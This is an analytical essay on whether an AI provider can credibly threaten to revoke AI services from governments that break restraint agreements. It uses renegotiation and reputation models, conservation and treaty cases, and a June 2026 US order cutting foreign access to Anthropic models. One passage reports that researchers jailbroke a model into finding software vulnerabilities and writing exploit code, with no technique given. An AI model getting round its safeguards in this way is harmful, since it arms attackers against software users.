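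Suppose the provider's sympathy, worth 3 in all, is entirely for hospital patients and people in the path of a flood. The benefit is worth 10 to the recipient's government, which cares less about these people than the provider does, and the services that protect them account for only 1 of that 10. A broader exemption that also covered schools and other public services would preserve 3 of the 10. The provider's earnings are spread evenly over the whole benefit.

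| | No exemption | Hospitals and flood warnings exempt | All public services exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can lose per period | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Chance of revocation needed to deter it | 60% | 67% | 86% |
| Cost of a cutoff to the provider per period | 6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Longest cutoff the provider would start if certain of success | 8 periods | 13 periods | 14 periods |
| Longest the recipient would hold out | 8 periods | 10 periods | 18 periods |

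The narrow exemption is the best of these arrangements for the provider. It removes all of the loss the provider would suffer out of sympathy and weakens the threat by only a tenth, so the provider can again outlast the recipient. The broad exemption reduces the provider's losses only a little further and lets the recipient hold out for almost twice as long. In general, a service is worth exempting if the provider cares a lot about the people who depend on it and their government cares little.

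The narrow exemption removes compassion as a reason to keep supplying a defector, but most of the original problem remains because the provider still has revenue and goodwill to protect. A cutoff still costs it 2.7 in lost earnings, so in a single round it would still supply a defector.

The exemption may weaken deterrence less than the table suggests. The figures for no exemption are based on the assumption that the recipient finds a threat to hospitals as believable as a threat to industry. If the recipient never believed that the provider would turn off flood warnings, promising to keep them on doesn't weaken the threat. Announcing the exemption in advance also means the recipient can't later point to patients in danger as a reason to stop the whole cutoff.

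Schools are a harder case because a child who loses an AI tutor may be harmed slowly and out of sight, whereas a flood that arrives without warning makes the news. Svensson (2006) reports Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate that a food shortage needs 40,000 times as many casualties as an earthquake to have the same chance of appearing on American network news. They also found that American disaster relief depends heavily on what else is in the news at the time. Public pressure to spare a service may therefore depend more on how visible the harm is than on how serious it is, and a recipient that understands this will publicise the victims most likely to attract coverage.

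A recipient could also abuse an exemption by labeling a ministry's computing as medical or sending other work through a hospital's account. Even honest use can help a forbidden project. In the aid models Kumar reviews, governments invest less of their own money when a donor pays for investment. Similarly, a government whose hospitals run on the provider's computing power can move its own chips and engineers to the project. Exempting a narrow service, such as a flood forecast delivered as a finished product, frees fewer of those resources than exempting general-purpose computing for an entire health system.

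## Renegotiation: when both sides would rather skip the punishment

Earlier sections considered a provider that decides on a cutoff alone and begins one only when it sees a fair chance of bringing the defector back to restraint. In a relationship with no fixed end, the two sides can also agree beforehand how long a cutoff will last, what the defector must do during it and what will happen to a provider that is too lenient. Such an agreement can give each side, acting alone, a good reason to carry out every threat in it. The agreement may still fail after a defection, because both sides would rather agree to skip the punishment.

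### An agreement that punishes leniency

Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and the provider learns of a defection only at the end of the period, so a cutoff begins in the next one. As long as neither side has broken the agreement, the recipient shows restraint and the provider supplies the benefits. If the recipient defects, the provider cuts it off for one period, during which the recipient must show restraint, and then supply resumes. If the recipient defects during the cutoff, the provider cuts it off for another period. If the provider supplies when it should cut off, or cuts off without cause, the recipient may defect for one period while the provider supplies, and then both return to the agreement.

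The table gives the value today of each path, counting all later periods at a discount.

| What happens from now on | Recipient | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| The bargain continues | 100 | 110 |
| One period of cutoff, then the bargain resumes | 90 | 107 |
| One period of permitted defection, then the bargain resumes | 106 | 102 |

Neither side can gain by breaking these rules on its own. A recipient that defects while the bargain holds gets 16 and then the cutoff path, for a total of 16 + 0.9 × 90 = 97, which is less than 100. If it defects during the cutoff, it gets 6 + 0.9 × 90 = 87, which is less than 90. A provider that supplies during the cutoff gets 11 and then faces a period of defection, for a total of 11 + 0.9 × 102 = 102.8, which is less than 107. A provider that cuts off the recipient without cause gets 99.8 instead of 110. During a period of permitted defection, each side's action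 already maximizes its immediate payoff. The agreement is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it gives the provider a reason to cut off a defector that it would always supply in a single round.

But once the recipient has defected, both sides do better if they ignore the defection. Going through with the cutoff is worth 90 to the recipient and 107 to the provider, while resuming the bargain at once is worth 100 and 110. The recipient only has to propose resuming it. If the recipient expects the provider to agree, defecting is worth 16 + 0.9 × 100 = 106, more than the 100 from keeping the bargain, so it defects. If it expects forgiveness every time, it defects in every period.

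Ray (2006), in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, traces the difficulty to theorists' usual assumption that the parties talk at the start, choose a good agreement and then never discuss it again. If they can also talk after a defection, the same reasoning that led them to a good agreement will lead them to drop its punishments. They can therefore end up cooperating less than if they had negotiated once and then lost touch.

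### Which agreements survive

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) provides the standard test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no path it prescribes, after any history, is better for both parties than another path it prescribes. The reasoning is that the parties already regard every path in their agreement as workable, so they will not stay on one when both prefer another. Bernheim and Ray independently published the same definition that year. The agreement above fails this test because both sides prefer continuing the bargain to the cutoff. Its punishment for a lenient provider is not a problem, since the recipient gains from carrying it out.

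Farrell and Maskin also worked out which payoffs can pass the test if the parties are patient enough. Let v₁ and v₂ be what the agreement gives the two parties per period on average. For each party i there must be a punishment, a pair of actions aⁱ, such that

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

Here cᵢ(aⁱ) is the most the offender can get while being punished, and gⱼ(aⁱ) is what the punisher gets while punishing. The punishment must leave the offender worse off than under the agreement, however the offender responds, and must leave the punisher at least as well off. These conditions are also necessary, except that the first may hold as an equality.

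Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, found a mistake in the proof. One step relied on a mixture of outcomes that the players could reach only by coordinating their random choices, which the model does not allow. He believed that the conditions were still sufficient. The published version, *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), gave a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions. The mistake is in the proof that the conditions are sufficient, so it doesn't affect the AI example, which fails a necessary condition.

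The best-known game that passes the test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. In Farrell and Maskin's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual cheating gives each 0. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. A threat to cheat forever after any violation fails the test, because both players would rather return to 2 than stay at 0. The punishment that passes requires the offender to cooperate for a while as the other player cheats. The punisher then gets 3 instead of 2, and so has no wish to stop early.

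Farrell conjectured in 1983 that no cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1989) disproved this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, using punishments that benefit the punisher. Farrell and Maskin (1989) accepted the result in their reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, and added that cooperation in this game requires no more patience when the players can renegotiate than when they cannot.

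The AI provider, by contrast, gets 11 a period from the bargain but only 8 while punishing. It would need at least 11 while punishing to have no reason to skip the punishment. No other punishment would solve this, because the provider earns 11 only when it supplies the full benefit to a recipient that shows restraint, which is not a punishment. Greater patience makes no difference either.

A looser agreement could survive renegotiation. Suppose the recipient may run a forbidden project in one period out of five. The recipient then averages 11.2 a period and the provider averages 9.4. As a punishment, the provider could halve the benefit while the recipient shows restraint. The provider would get 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, slightly more than usual, and the recipient could get no more than 5 + 6 = 11, slightly less than usual. The provider is willing to punish because loosening the agreement has lowered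 its usual payoff below what it gets from punishing. This is a poor solution for frontier AI, since one period of running the project may be enough to train the forbidden model.

### Making the provider whole

Payments can achieve the same thing without giving up any restraint. The defector can pay the provider a fine during the cutoff, or the provider can pay the recipient a subsidy while the bargain holds and save that money when it revokes the benefit. Either payment must be at least 3 a period, the amount the provider loses by not supplying. The table shows both at exactly 3, with the recipient's payoff first in each cell.

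| | No payment | Fine of 3 | Subsidy of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each period of the bargain | 10, 11 | 10, 11 | 13, 8 |
| Each period of cutoff, with restraint | 0, 8 | −3, 11 | 0, 8 |
| Value of going through with the cutoff | 90, 107 | 87, 110 | 117, 80 |
| Value of skipping it | 100, 110 | 100, 110 | 130, 80 |

With either payment, the provider no longer gains by skipping the cutoff, and the agreement passes the weak test. Both versions also deter defection. With the fine, defecting is worth 16 + 0.9 × 87 = 94.3, compared with 100 for restraint. With the subsidy, defecting is worth 19 + 0.9 × 117 = 124.3, compared with 130 for restraint.

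The fine costs the provider nothing if nobody defects, but after a defection the provider has to collect it from a government that has just broken its word. That government will pay only if paying is better than continuing to defect without the benefit, which is worth 6 a period to it, or 60 in all. Since the cutoff path is worth 90 to the government before the fine, it will pay up to 30. It would refuse to pay more, so the provider could collect a larger fine only if it already had the money within reach, for example in escrow.

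The provider can withdraw the subsidy without the defector's cooperation. But it has to pay the subsidy in every period that the bargain holds, which lowers the bargain's value to the provider from 110 to 80. That is still much better than the 30 it gets from supplying a permanent defector.

The provider could give the subsidy by lowering the price of its service, so that the recipient gets the margin. But part of the revocation cost of 3 is goodwill, such as an ally's friendship, so selling at cost would probably not be enough. If the provider's concern about harm to the recipient's public raises the cost of revocation to 6, the fine or subsidy must also be at least 6, and larger still if the provider cares about the people who would pay the fine or receive the subsidy.

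A threat to withdraw a benefit is least credible when the provider profits from supplying it, whether the two sides deal once or repeatedly. Because the provider would lose its profit by withdrawing, both sides have an interest in overlooking a breach.

Once the subsidy exceeds 3, the bargain becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a subsidy of 4, the provider gets 7 a period while the bargain holds but would get 8 by cutting off a recipient that was still showing restraint, so in a single round it would break its promise to supply. In a continuing relationship, the recipient can respond to an unprovoked cutoff by defecting for a period. That threat also remains credible when the two sides can renegotiate, because the recipient gains from carrying it out. Each side now gives something up by keeping the agreement, so each can gain from punishing the other.

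### Does the old agreement still count?

Theorists disagree about whether weak renegotiation-proofness is the right test, but it is certainly too lenient in one respect. Farrell and Maskin point out that repeating a single-round equilibrium forever always passes, because the agreement contains no better path to switch to. In the AI example, an arrangement in which the recipient always defects and the provider always supplies would therefore pass. Ray adds that a set of outcomes can pass even though the parties could use those same outcomes as rewards and punishments to support something much better for both. Anyone who understood this would no longer treat the original set as the limit of what was possible.

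The test may also be too strict. Farrell and Maskin assume that the original agreement loses its force once the parties agree to skip a punishment. They describe a rival theory by DeMarzo, in which a social norm backs the original agreement and either party can insist on returning to it at any time. In the AI example, this would give the provider a good reason to refuse the recipient's offer. If the provider supplied as agreed, the recipient could invoke the original rules, which would allow it to defect for a period because the provider had been too lenient. The provider would then get 102.8, compared with 107 from the cutoff.

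Pearce, whose work they also describe, lets an agreement contain a path that both parties dislike, so long as that path is no worse for both than the worst path in any rival agreement. If every workable agreement needs some harsh punishment, the parties gain little by abandoning one to escape its punishment. On this view, a provider that forgives a defection should consider what will deter the next one.

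Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model renegotiation as explicit offers. At the end of each period, one party may get a chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. Later play can depend on who proposed and who refused. They compare this to a bribe, where the person who refuses and exposes it may earn a reward while the person who offered it gets punished. A punishment that both sides dislike can then survive, because neither dares to propose skipping it or because whoever receives the offer would gain by refusing. They conclude that weak renegotiation-proofness rules out some agreements that would hold.

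How far this helps the provider depends on who offers to skip the cutoff. If the provider makes the offer, the recipient could refuse and claim a period of permitted defection, which is worth 106 to it, compared with 100 from accepting. The provider would then get 102 instead of 107, so it would not make the offer. But the recipient has the most to gain from skipping the cutoff, and the provider would find the recipient's offer much harder to refuse. Resuming the bargain is worth 110 to the provider, and without payments no path is worth more, so nothing could reward the provider for refusing.

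Safronov and Strulovici's general result is consistent with this. As chances to make offers become more frequent, the lowest average payoff that a stable arrangement can impose on a patient recipient rises towards 10 a period, which is what it gets by keeping the bargain. Fines would change this, because a provider that expected to receive a fine of 8 after refusing an offer would get 115 from the cutoff and could refuse without losing out. Outside the model, a provider could also do so if other recipients were watching.

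### Buying a way out

Parties that can pay each other have more ways to escape a punishment. Under the agreement with a fine of 3, the cutoff path is worth 87 to the defector and 110 to the provider. The defector could offer 5 to have supply resume at once. Both would accept this settlement, since it would be worth 95 to the defector and 115 to the provider. A recipient that foresaw it would defect, because 16 + 0.9 × 95 = 101.5, which exceeds 100.

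The weak test misses this escape because the settlement is not part of the agreement. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test would catch it. An equilibrium passes that test, and is called strongly renegotiation-proof, if it passes the weak test and no other equilibrium that passes the weak test offers both parties more at any point. Some games have no such equilibrium. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, showed that one always exists in two-player games if the players are patient and have enough money to transfer. In the equilibria they construct, an offender typically pays a fine and also suffers a period of unfavourable treatment. They explain that a fine alone is not enough, because if the provider kept supplying and only demanded money, the recipient could refuse to pay and go on defecting for 16 a period.

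A settlement can still deter defection if the defector loses enough by it, which depends on how the two sides divide the gain from settling. The recipient gains 6 now by defecting, so a loss of about 6.7 in the next period is enough to deter it. With a fine of 10, the cutoff path would be worth 117 to the provider, so the provider would refuse any settlement below 7. Such an agreement would deter defection even if the provider never completed a cutoff.

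Tests of renegotiation-proofness leave out how the parties divide the gains from agreement. Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* models this division through bargaining at the start of every period. If the parties fail to agree, neither pays the other, and they may treat each other badly until they bargain again. If they agree, they choose the best joint plan and share the gain over disagreement according to their bargaining power. In equilibrium they always agree, but the prospect of disagreement determines the terms.

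In the AI example, if the two sides can't agree on a settlement after a defection, the provider cuts off supply for a period. Avoiding the cutoff is worth 10 to the recipient and 3 to the provider, or 13 in total. If they split this equally, the defector pays 3.5, supply resumes, and the defector ends up with 96.5. This doesn't deter defection, which is then worth 16 + 0.9 × 96.5, or about 102.9, compared with 100 for complying. To make defection unprofitable, the settlement must leave the recipient with no more than about 93.3, which means it keeps only about a quarter of the 13. A recipient that the provider badly needs, such as a close ally or a very large customer, would probably get more.

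A subsidy can compensate for a provider's weak bargaining position, because a disagreement interrupts the subsidy too. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, a subsidy of about 3.2 a period is enough to deter defection. If the recipient had all the power, the subsidy would have to be about 9.7, leaving the provider with 1.3 a period, less than the 3 it would get from supplying a recipient that always defects.

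### Paying villages not to clear forest

Conservation agreements are structured much like the proposed AI bargain. An outside organisation pays a community that lives near a forest or an animal's habitat not to exploit it, and no court can reliably enforce the deal. *Conservation Agreements* (Gjertsen, Groves and colleagues, 2017) applies Miller and Watson's theory to these deals. In each period the community protects the resource or exploits it, and the organisation decides whether to pay for an inspection. If an inspection finds damage, the parties expect to renegotiate at once, and the community's punishment is a smaller payment.

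In their model, the agreement works better when the community has more bargaining power. Suppose protection is worth 10 a period to the charity, exploitation is worth 4 to the community, an inspection costs 1 and always finds any damage, and δ is 0.9. By their formula, the charity must inspect 39 per cent of the time if the community has a quarter of the bargaining power, but only 19 per cent if it has half. A community with no bargaining power could not count on any future reward, so it would have nothing to lose by exploiting the forest, and cooperation would collapse.

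This is the reverse of the AI example, where a powerful recipient escapes punishment too easily. The charity loses money on every payment, so the community mainly worries about whether it will pay, whereas the AI provider makes money on every sale, so the doubt is whether it will stop selling. A subsidised AI benefit would be closer to the conservation case.

Gjertsen and colleagues compare the model with three real agreements. In one, made in 2006, Conservation International agreed to give a commune in Cambodia water buffalo, money for a teacher and a school, and pay for forest patrols, costing about $8,760 a year in total. In the first year, villagers cleared about 12 hectares of protected forest. Under the agreement, families that broke the rules were to lose their buffalo, and if three or more did so, the commune's benefits were to be halved for a year. The parties waived the penalty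 clause once and negotiated different terms. The commune named those responsible and put another 12 hectares under protection. The families could farm the cleared land for one season, and the next year's buffalo were reduced from four to two. Conservation International warned that it would not be so flexible again. The commune kept to the agreement for the next two years, until a land reform superseded it.

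The extra 12 hectares acted as a fine in kind. The charity got something for giving up the full sanction, and the commune still lost by its violation. Renegotiation here replaced the full sanction with a punishment both sides preferred, as Miller and Watson's theory predicts.

In Laos, conservationists waived the punishment and got nothing in return. From 2003, the Wildlife Conservation Society and the Smithsonian Institution offered villages a yearly payment, initially $300, if the local population of endangered Eld's deer grew. After the first year the population had not changed, but the villagers were enthusiastic and the conservationists paid. After the second year the count had fallen and rice paddies had spread into the deer's habitat. The conservationists paid again, partly because they feared losing the villagers' cooperation and partly because the villagers needed the money for school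 expenses. They abandoned the scheme soon afterwards.

The payment was a pure cost to the charity, so withholding it would have saved money, as withholding a subsidy is supposed to. That saving evidently did not outweigh sympathy and the wish to stay on good terms. There were also so few deer that the count was unreliable, which made a punishment harder to justify.

The third agreement protects a breeding ground of grey whales in Mexico. A separate foundation holds a fund that began with $650,000, and it pays the community about $25,000 a year if inspectors find that the community has complied. The community always has, so nobody knows whether the foundation would stop paying. The contract says payments must end for good after permanent damage, but Gjertsen and colleagues expect that even then the parties would do better to renegotiate. They do not treat three cases as a statistical test.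 Their model predicts no violations, so Cambodia and Laos fit it only if the parties were still learning how to deal with each other.

### Treaties with many members

With more than two parties, the punishers have to agree among themselves. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses renegotiation-proofness to explain why some environmental treaties attract nearly every country and others only a few. In its model, each of N identical countries either cooperates, for instance by cutting pollution, or does not. If z countries cooperate, each cooperating country gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating, and each non-cooperating country gets bz.

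If one country defects, it must make amends by cooperating alone for a period while the rest stop. Each of the others then gets b. If they forgave the defector and all resumed cooperation at once, each would get dN − c. They are willing to carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, which means that

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

The more countries there are, the more they lose by suspending cooperation to punish one of them. If b and d are both 1 and c is 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 from it. If b and d are 3 and c is 4, each of 150 countries would gain 446 from full cooperation, but no more than two countries can sustain it. Barrett concludes that treaties can achieve full worldwide cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

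He argues that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, fits this pattern. A ban was so clearly worth its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country adopted it, so the treaty had less to achieve. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable means of deterring free-riders.

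Barrett's limit would apply to a treaty that responded to one state's forbidden project by releasing all the other members from their promises. If there were many members and a great deal depended on their restraint, they would prefer to overlook the violation. An AI provider can avoid this limit if it can cut off one defector while every other recipient keeps its benefits and continues its restraint. A coalition of providers has a different weakness, because a defector might not need to persuade the whole coalition to skip a cutoff if one member would resume supply. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their tests are adequate for more than two players, because some players could make a separate deal.

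*The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi 2004) tested two implications of Barrett's model in a laboratory experiment designed to match it closely, and found very little support for either. The model implies that more players cooperate when cooperation is more expensive, and that the number who cooperate does not depend on the size of the group. People may be more willing to carry out a punishment that hurts everyone than the theory allows, or they may fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to renegotiation. In either case, the formula is a weak basis for predicting how many states an AI agreement could keep.

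## Reputation: carrying out threats and remaining a reliable supplier

If a provider supplies only one government, it can forgive a defection and lose only that government's restraint. If it supplies several, the others may see the defector keep its benefits and decide that they can defect too. But if the provider withdraws the benefits, the others may worry that they will be next and look for another supplier.

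The provider therefore has two reputations to protect. Recipients that are thinking of defecting care whether it carries out its threats, while recipients that mean to keep their promises and businesses that build on its services care whether it supplies reliably. A cutoff that makes the provider's threats more believable can also make it look like a less reliable supplier.

### The chain-store paradox

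The economist Reinhard Selten described a difficulty with building a reputation for carrying out threats in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival will open a shop. The rival in the nineteenth town knows that a price war there would not change this, so it opens a shop too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the logic but wrote that in the chain's place he would still fight the first few rivals to deter the rest, and that he would be very surprised if it didn't work.

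An AI provider whose recipients decide one after another is in the same position. By Selten's logic it would supply every defector, so every recipient would defect.

Two papers from 1982 explained why fighting might work after all: *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In both, the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of chain they face. In the AI example, suppose the recipients see some chance that the provider is committed, meaning it will cut off every defector and nobody else, however much it loses by doing so. An uncommitted provider then has a reason to behave like a committed one.

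An uncommitted provider would keep supplying the last recipient after a defection, so that recipient is deterred only if it puts the chance that the provider is committed at 60 per cent or more. Suppose that two recipients have still to decide, and that both put this chance at 36 per cent. If the first defects, an uncommitted provider would like to deter the second by cutting off the first. But if uncommitted providers always did this, a cutoff would leave the second recipient's belief at 36 per cent, which is too low to deter it. In equilibrium, an uncommitted provider therefore sometimes cuts off the first recipient, with a probability that makes a cutoff raise the second recipient's belief to 60 per cent. The overall chance of a cutoff is then 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, which is exactly enough to deter the first recipient.

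Each additional recipient multiplies the required belief by 0.6 again. With n recipients still to decide, the next one is deterred if it puts the chance that the provider is committed at

0.6ⁿ or more.

The table also shows the belief needed if a recipient would keep a quarter of the benefit after a cutoff. For a single recipient, it rises to 80 per cent.

| Recipients still to decide | Belief needed if the whole benefit is revocable | Belief needed if the recipient keeps a quarter |
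|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 11% |

A slight suspicion that the provider means what it says can therefore protect an agreement with many members. Suppose there are ten recipients, the provider can withdraw the whole benefit, and the recipients initially see a 5 per cent chance that it means what it says. That chance is enough to deter a recipient from defecting while at least six recipients, including that one, have still to decide. The first five therefore keep their promises, and the sixth defects.

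In a single round, an uncommitted provider would rather supply a recipient that defected, and earn 3, than cut it off and earn nothing. But if the first of ten recipients defected by mistake, the provider would do much better to cut it off. Supplying it would reveal that the provider was uncommitted, so the other nine would defect too, and the provider would earn 3 from each of the ten, or 30 in total. If it cut the first recipient off, it would earn nothing from that one, 11 from each of the next four and 3 on average from each of the last five, or 59 in total, ignoring discounting.

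### Where the model fits an AI agreement

The model assumes that recipients are similar, so each can predict its own treatment from how the provider treated earlier ones. AI recipients would differ a great deal. A cutoff builds a reputation only to the extent that the provider loses something by it. Even an uncommitted provider would cut off a small customer that brings in almost nothing, so doing this gives a close ally little reason to expect the same treatment.

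For reputation to make the threat credible, everyone must also see both the defection and the provider's response. If the provider can forgive a defector secretly, it will still be tempted to do so, because forgiving won't damage its reputation. A provider that cuts off a defector secretly takes a loss without showing anyone else that it carries out its threats.

The known end matters because deterrence weakens as fewer recipients remain. If nobody knows which decision will be the last, Selten's chain of reasoning has no starting point, and the provider's fear of losing later recipients' restraint can support a threat even when everyone knows that the provider is uncommitted. This mostly helps an AI agreement, since few treaties have a fixed last day. But recipients could recreate the last round by defecting together. The provider would then have no later recipients to deter, so each recipient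 would have to be 60 per cent sure of a cutoff to be deterred, as if it were alone. A coordinated defection by several friendly governments is therefore harder to deter than the same defections one at a time.

### Evidence from sanctions threats

Timothy Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013) found that targets of American threats of economic sanctions were more likely to give in if the United States had recently imposed sanctions on another country that resisted, and less likely if it had recently backed down. The models of 1982 predict this pattern. Sanctions resemble an AI cutoff in that they usually reduce the sender's own trade.

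The finding is not conclusive, because the United States chose whom to threaten, and after sanctioning one country it may have picked easier targets or demanded less. Sanctions threats are also usually meant to change a country's policy, whereas a threat to revoke AI benefits is meant to hold a recipient to a promise it has already made.

Military crises offer less support for the importance of reputation. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that leaders in the crises he studied, from the 1930s and the Cold War, judged an opponent's threats mainly by its present power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. A recipient that reasons this way would look at how much the provider sells to it and how badly the provider needs its friendship. The provider would then gain little by carrying out a threat against another recipient, and would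 do better to reduce what it would lose by withdrawing the benefits.

The two findings are compatible if a record matters most where present interests are hard to judge. Outsiders can estimate what an AI firm earns in a country, but they can only guess how much a government values that country's goodwill. They would learn something about that from a history of cutoffs.

### The second audience

A recipient that intends to keep its promise cares less about what happens to defectors than about whether it can count on the benefit. If it is worried enough about being cut off even when it complies, the threat won't stop it from defecting. An erratic provider can therefore fail to deter defection, as can a lenient one whose recipients expect to keep the benefit after defecting.

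A provider with many recipients has a strong incentive to avoid unprovoked cutoffs if its recipients talk to one another. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, begin with a firm that employs two workers and cannot bind itself to pay them. If both quit when the firm cheats either one, the firm has more to lose by cheating. The firm might try to escape this punishment by making a secret deal with each worker, but Ali, Miller and Yang show that when one party deals with many others who can communicate, they can punish it as effectively as if renegotiation were impossible. AI recipients could respond to an unprovoked cutoff of one of them by buying less or by defecting. This makes the provider's promise to supply more believable, but not its threat to withdraw, because only the provider faces punishment by many others in this arrangement.

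Other recipients may mistake a justified cutoff for an unprovoked one. Suppose the provider cuts off a defector for one period, at a cost of 3. Ten other recipients, each earning the provider 3 a period, think the cutoff was arbitrary and buy a tenth less from then on. The provider loses a further 3 a period, a loss worth 27 today with a discount factor of δ = 0.9. The cutoff now costs 30 instead of 3. To be worthwhile, it must have a 42 per cent chance of bringing the defector back to restraint for good, instead of 4 per cent.

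The audience can have an equally large effect in the other direction. If the cutoff persuades one of the ten to keep a promise that it would otherwise have broken for good, the provider gains 8 a period, which has a present value of 72. With enough recipients watching, the revenue the provider loses from the defector becomes a small part of the decision.

### The American order of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can cut off access to a leading model. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

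Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the government to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The columnist Alex Lo (2026) writes in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips and other hardware.

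Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. The company said it disagreed with the order but would obey it.

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested less capable models, including some of its competitors', and found that they could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

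The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to selected American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the terms stated by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would no longer need an export licence, and in exchange it agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes early government access to some new models and a large allocation of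 computing power for government research.

The order is poor evidence that Washington would carry out a costly threat against a recipient that broke an agreement. It did not punish any state for breaking an agreement, since none had promised restraint in return for access to these models, and the conditions for restoring access applied to an American company, not a foreign government. The government evidently thought continued supply was dangerous, so in Schelling's terms the order was closer to acting on a warning than to carrying out a threat. The Commerce Department also made the decision, while much of the cost fell on Anthropic and its customers.

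It does show that a cutoff of model access can take effect within hours, and that the harm can spread widely when the provider cannot separate the cutoff's targets from everyone else.

### Allies and customers

The timing was awkward for Washington because the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days later. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that a European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that the Commission took the episode as further proof that Europe needed more technology of its own. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making cutoffs of foreign services normal.

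President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the United States' recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and he promised more money for French AI companies in case cooperation broke down. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, was milder. She praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access despite the restrictions.

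Macron's insurance policy is the most serious of these reactions for an AI agreement. An ally that loses faith in its supplier of frontier AI and builds its own has defected from the agreement that the supply was meant to support, whereas an ally that loses faith in its aircraft supplier can build its own aircraft without breaking any promise. Lesser forms of self-reliance also weaken deterrence, because the provider can't withdraw what recipients can get from domestic suppliers.

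European businesses reacted less strongly than politicians. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software firm ChapsVision told Reuters they already mixed American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, according to Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes other companies that resisted the call to buy European and warned that isolation would make them less efficient.

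A survey of 5,600 German firms suggests why. The ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, conducted it in July, just after the cutoff. According to Kiara's (2026) summary for the site European Cloud, 88 per cent of the firms used American cloud services, software or AI, and 31 per cent depended on them heavily. Only 32 per cent thought their dependence very risky, and among firms aware of the risk, 42 per cent planned to do nothing about it. Without a comparable survey from before June, nobody can tell how much the order changed these opinions, but the results don't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

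### How much it cost

Estimates of Anthropic's own losses are mostly guesses about the future. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, modelled the order's effect on Anthropic's value, then ran the model again after the government lifted the controls. Its pessimistic forecast of the company's value 90 days out rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its median forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch concluded that the reversal had undone roughly half to three-quarters of the order's damage in the pessimistic scenarios. These figures describe one forecaster's view of the risk to investors and don't measure lost sales.

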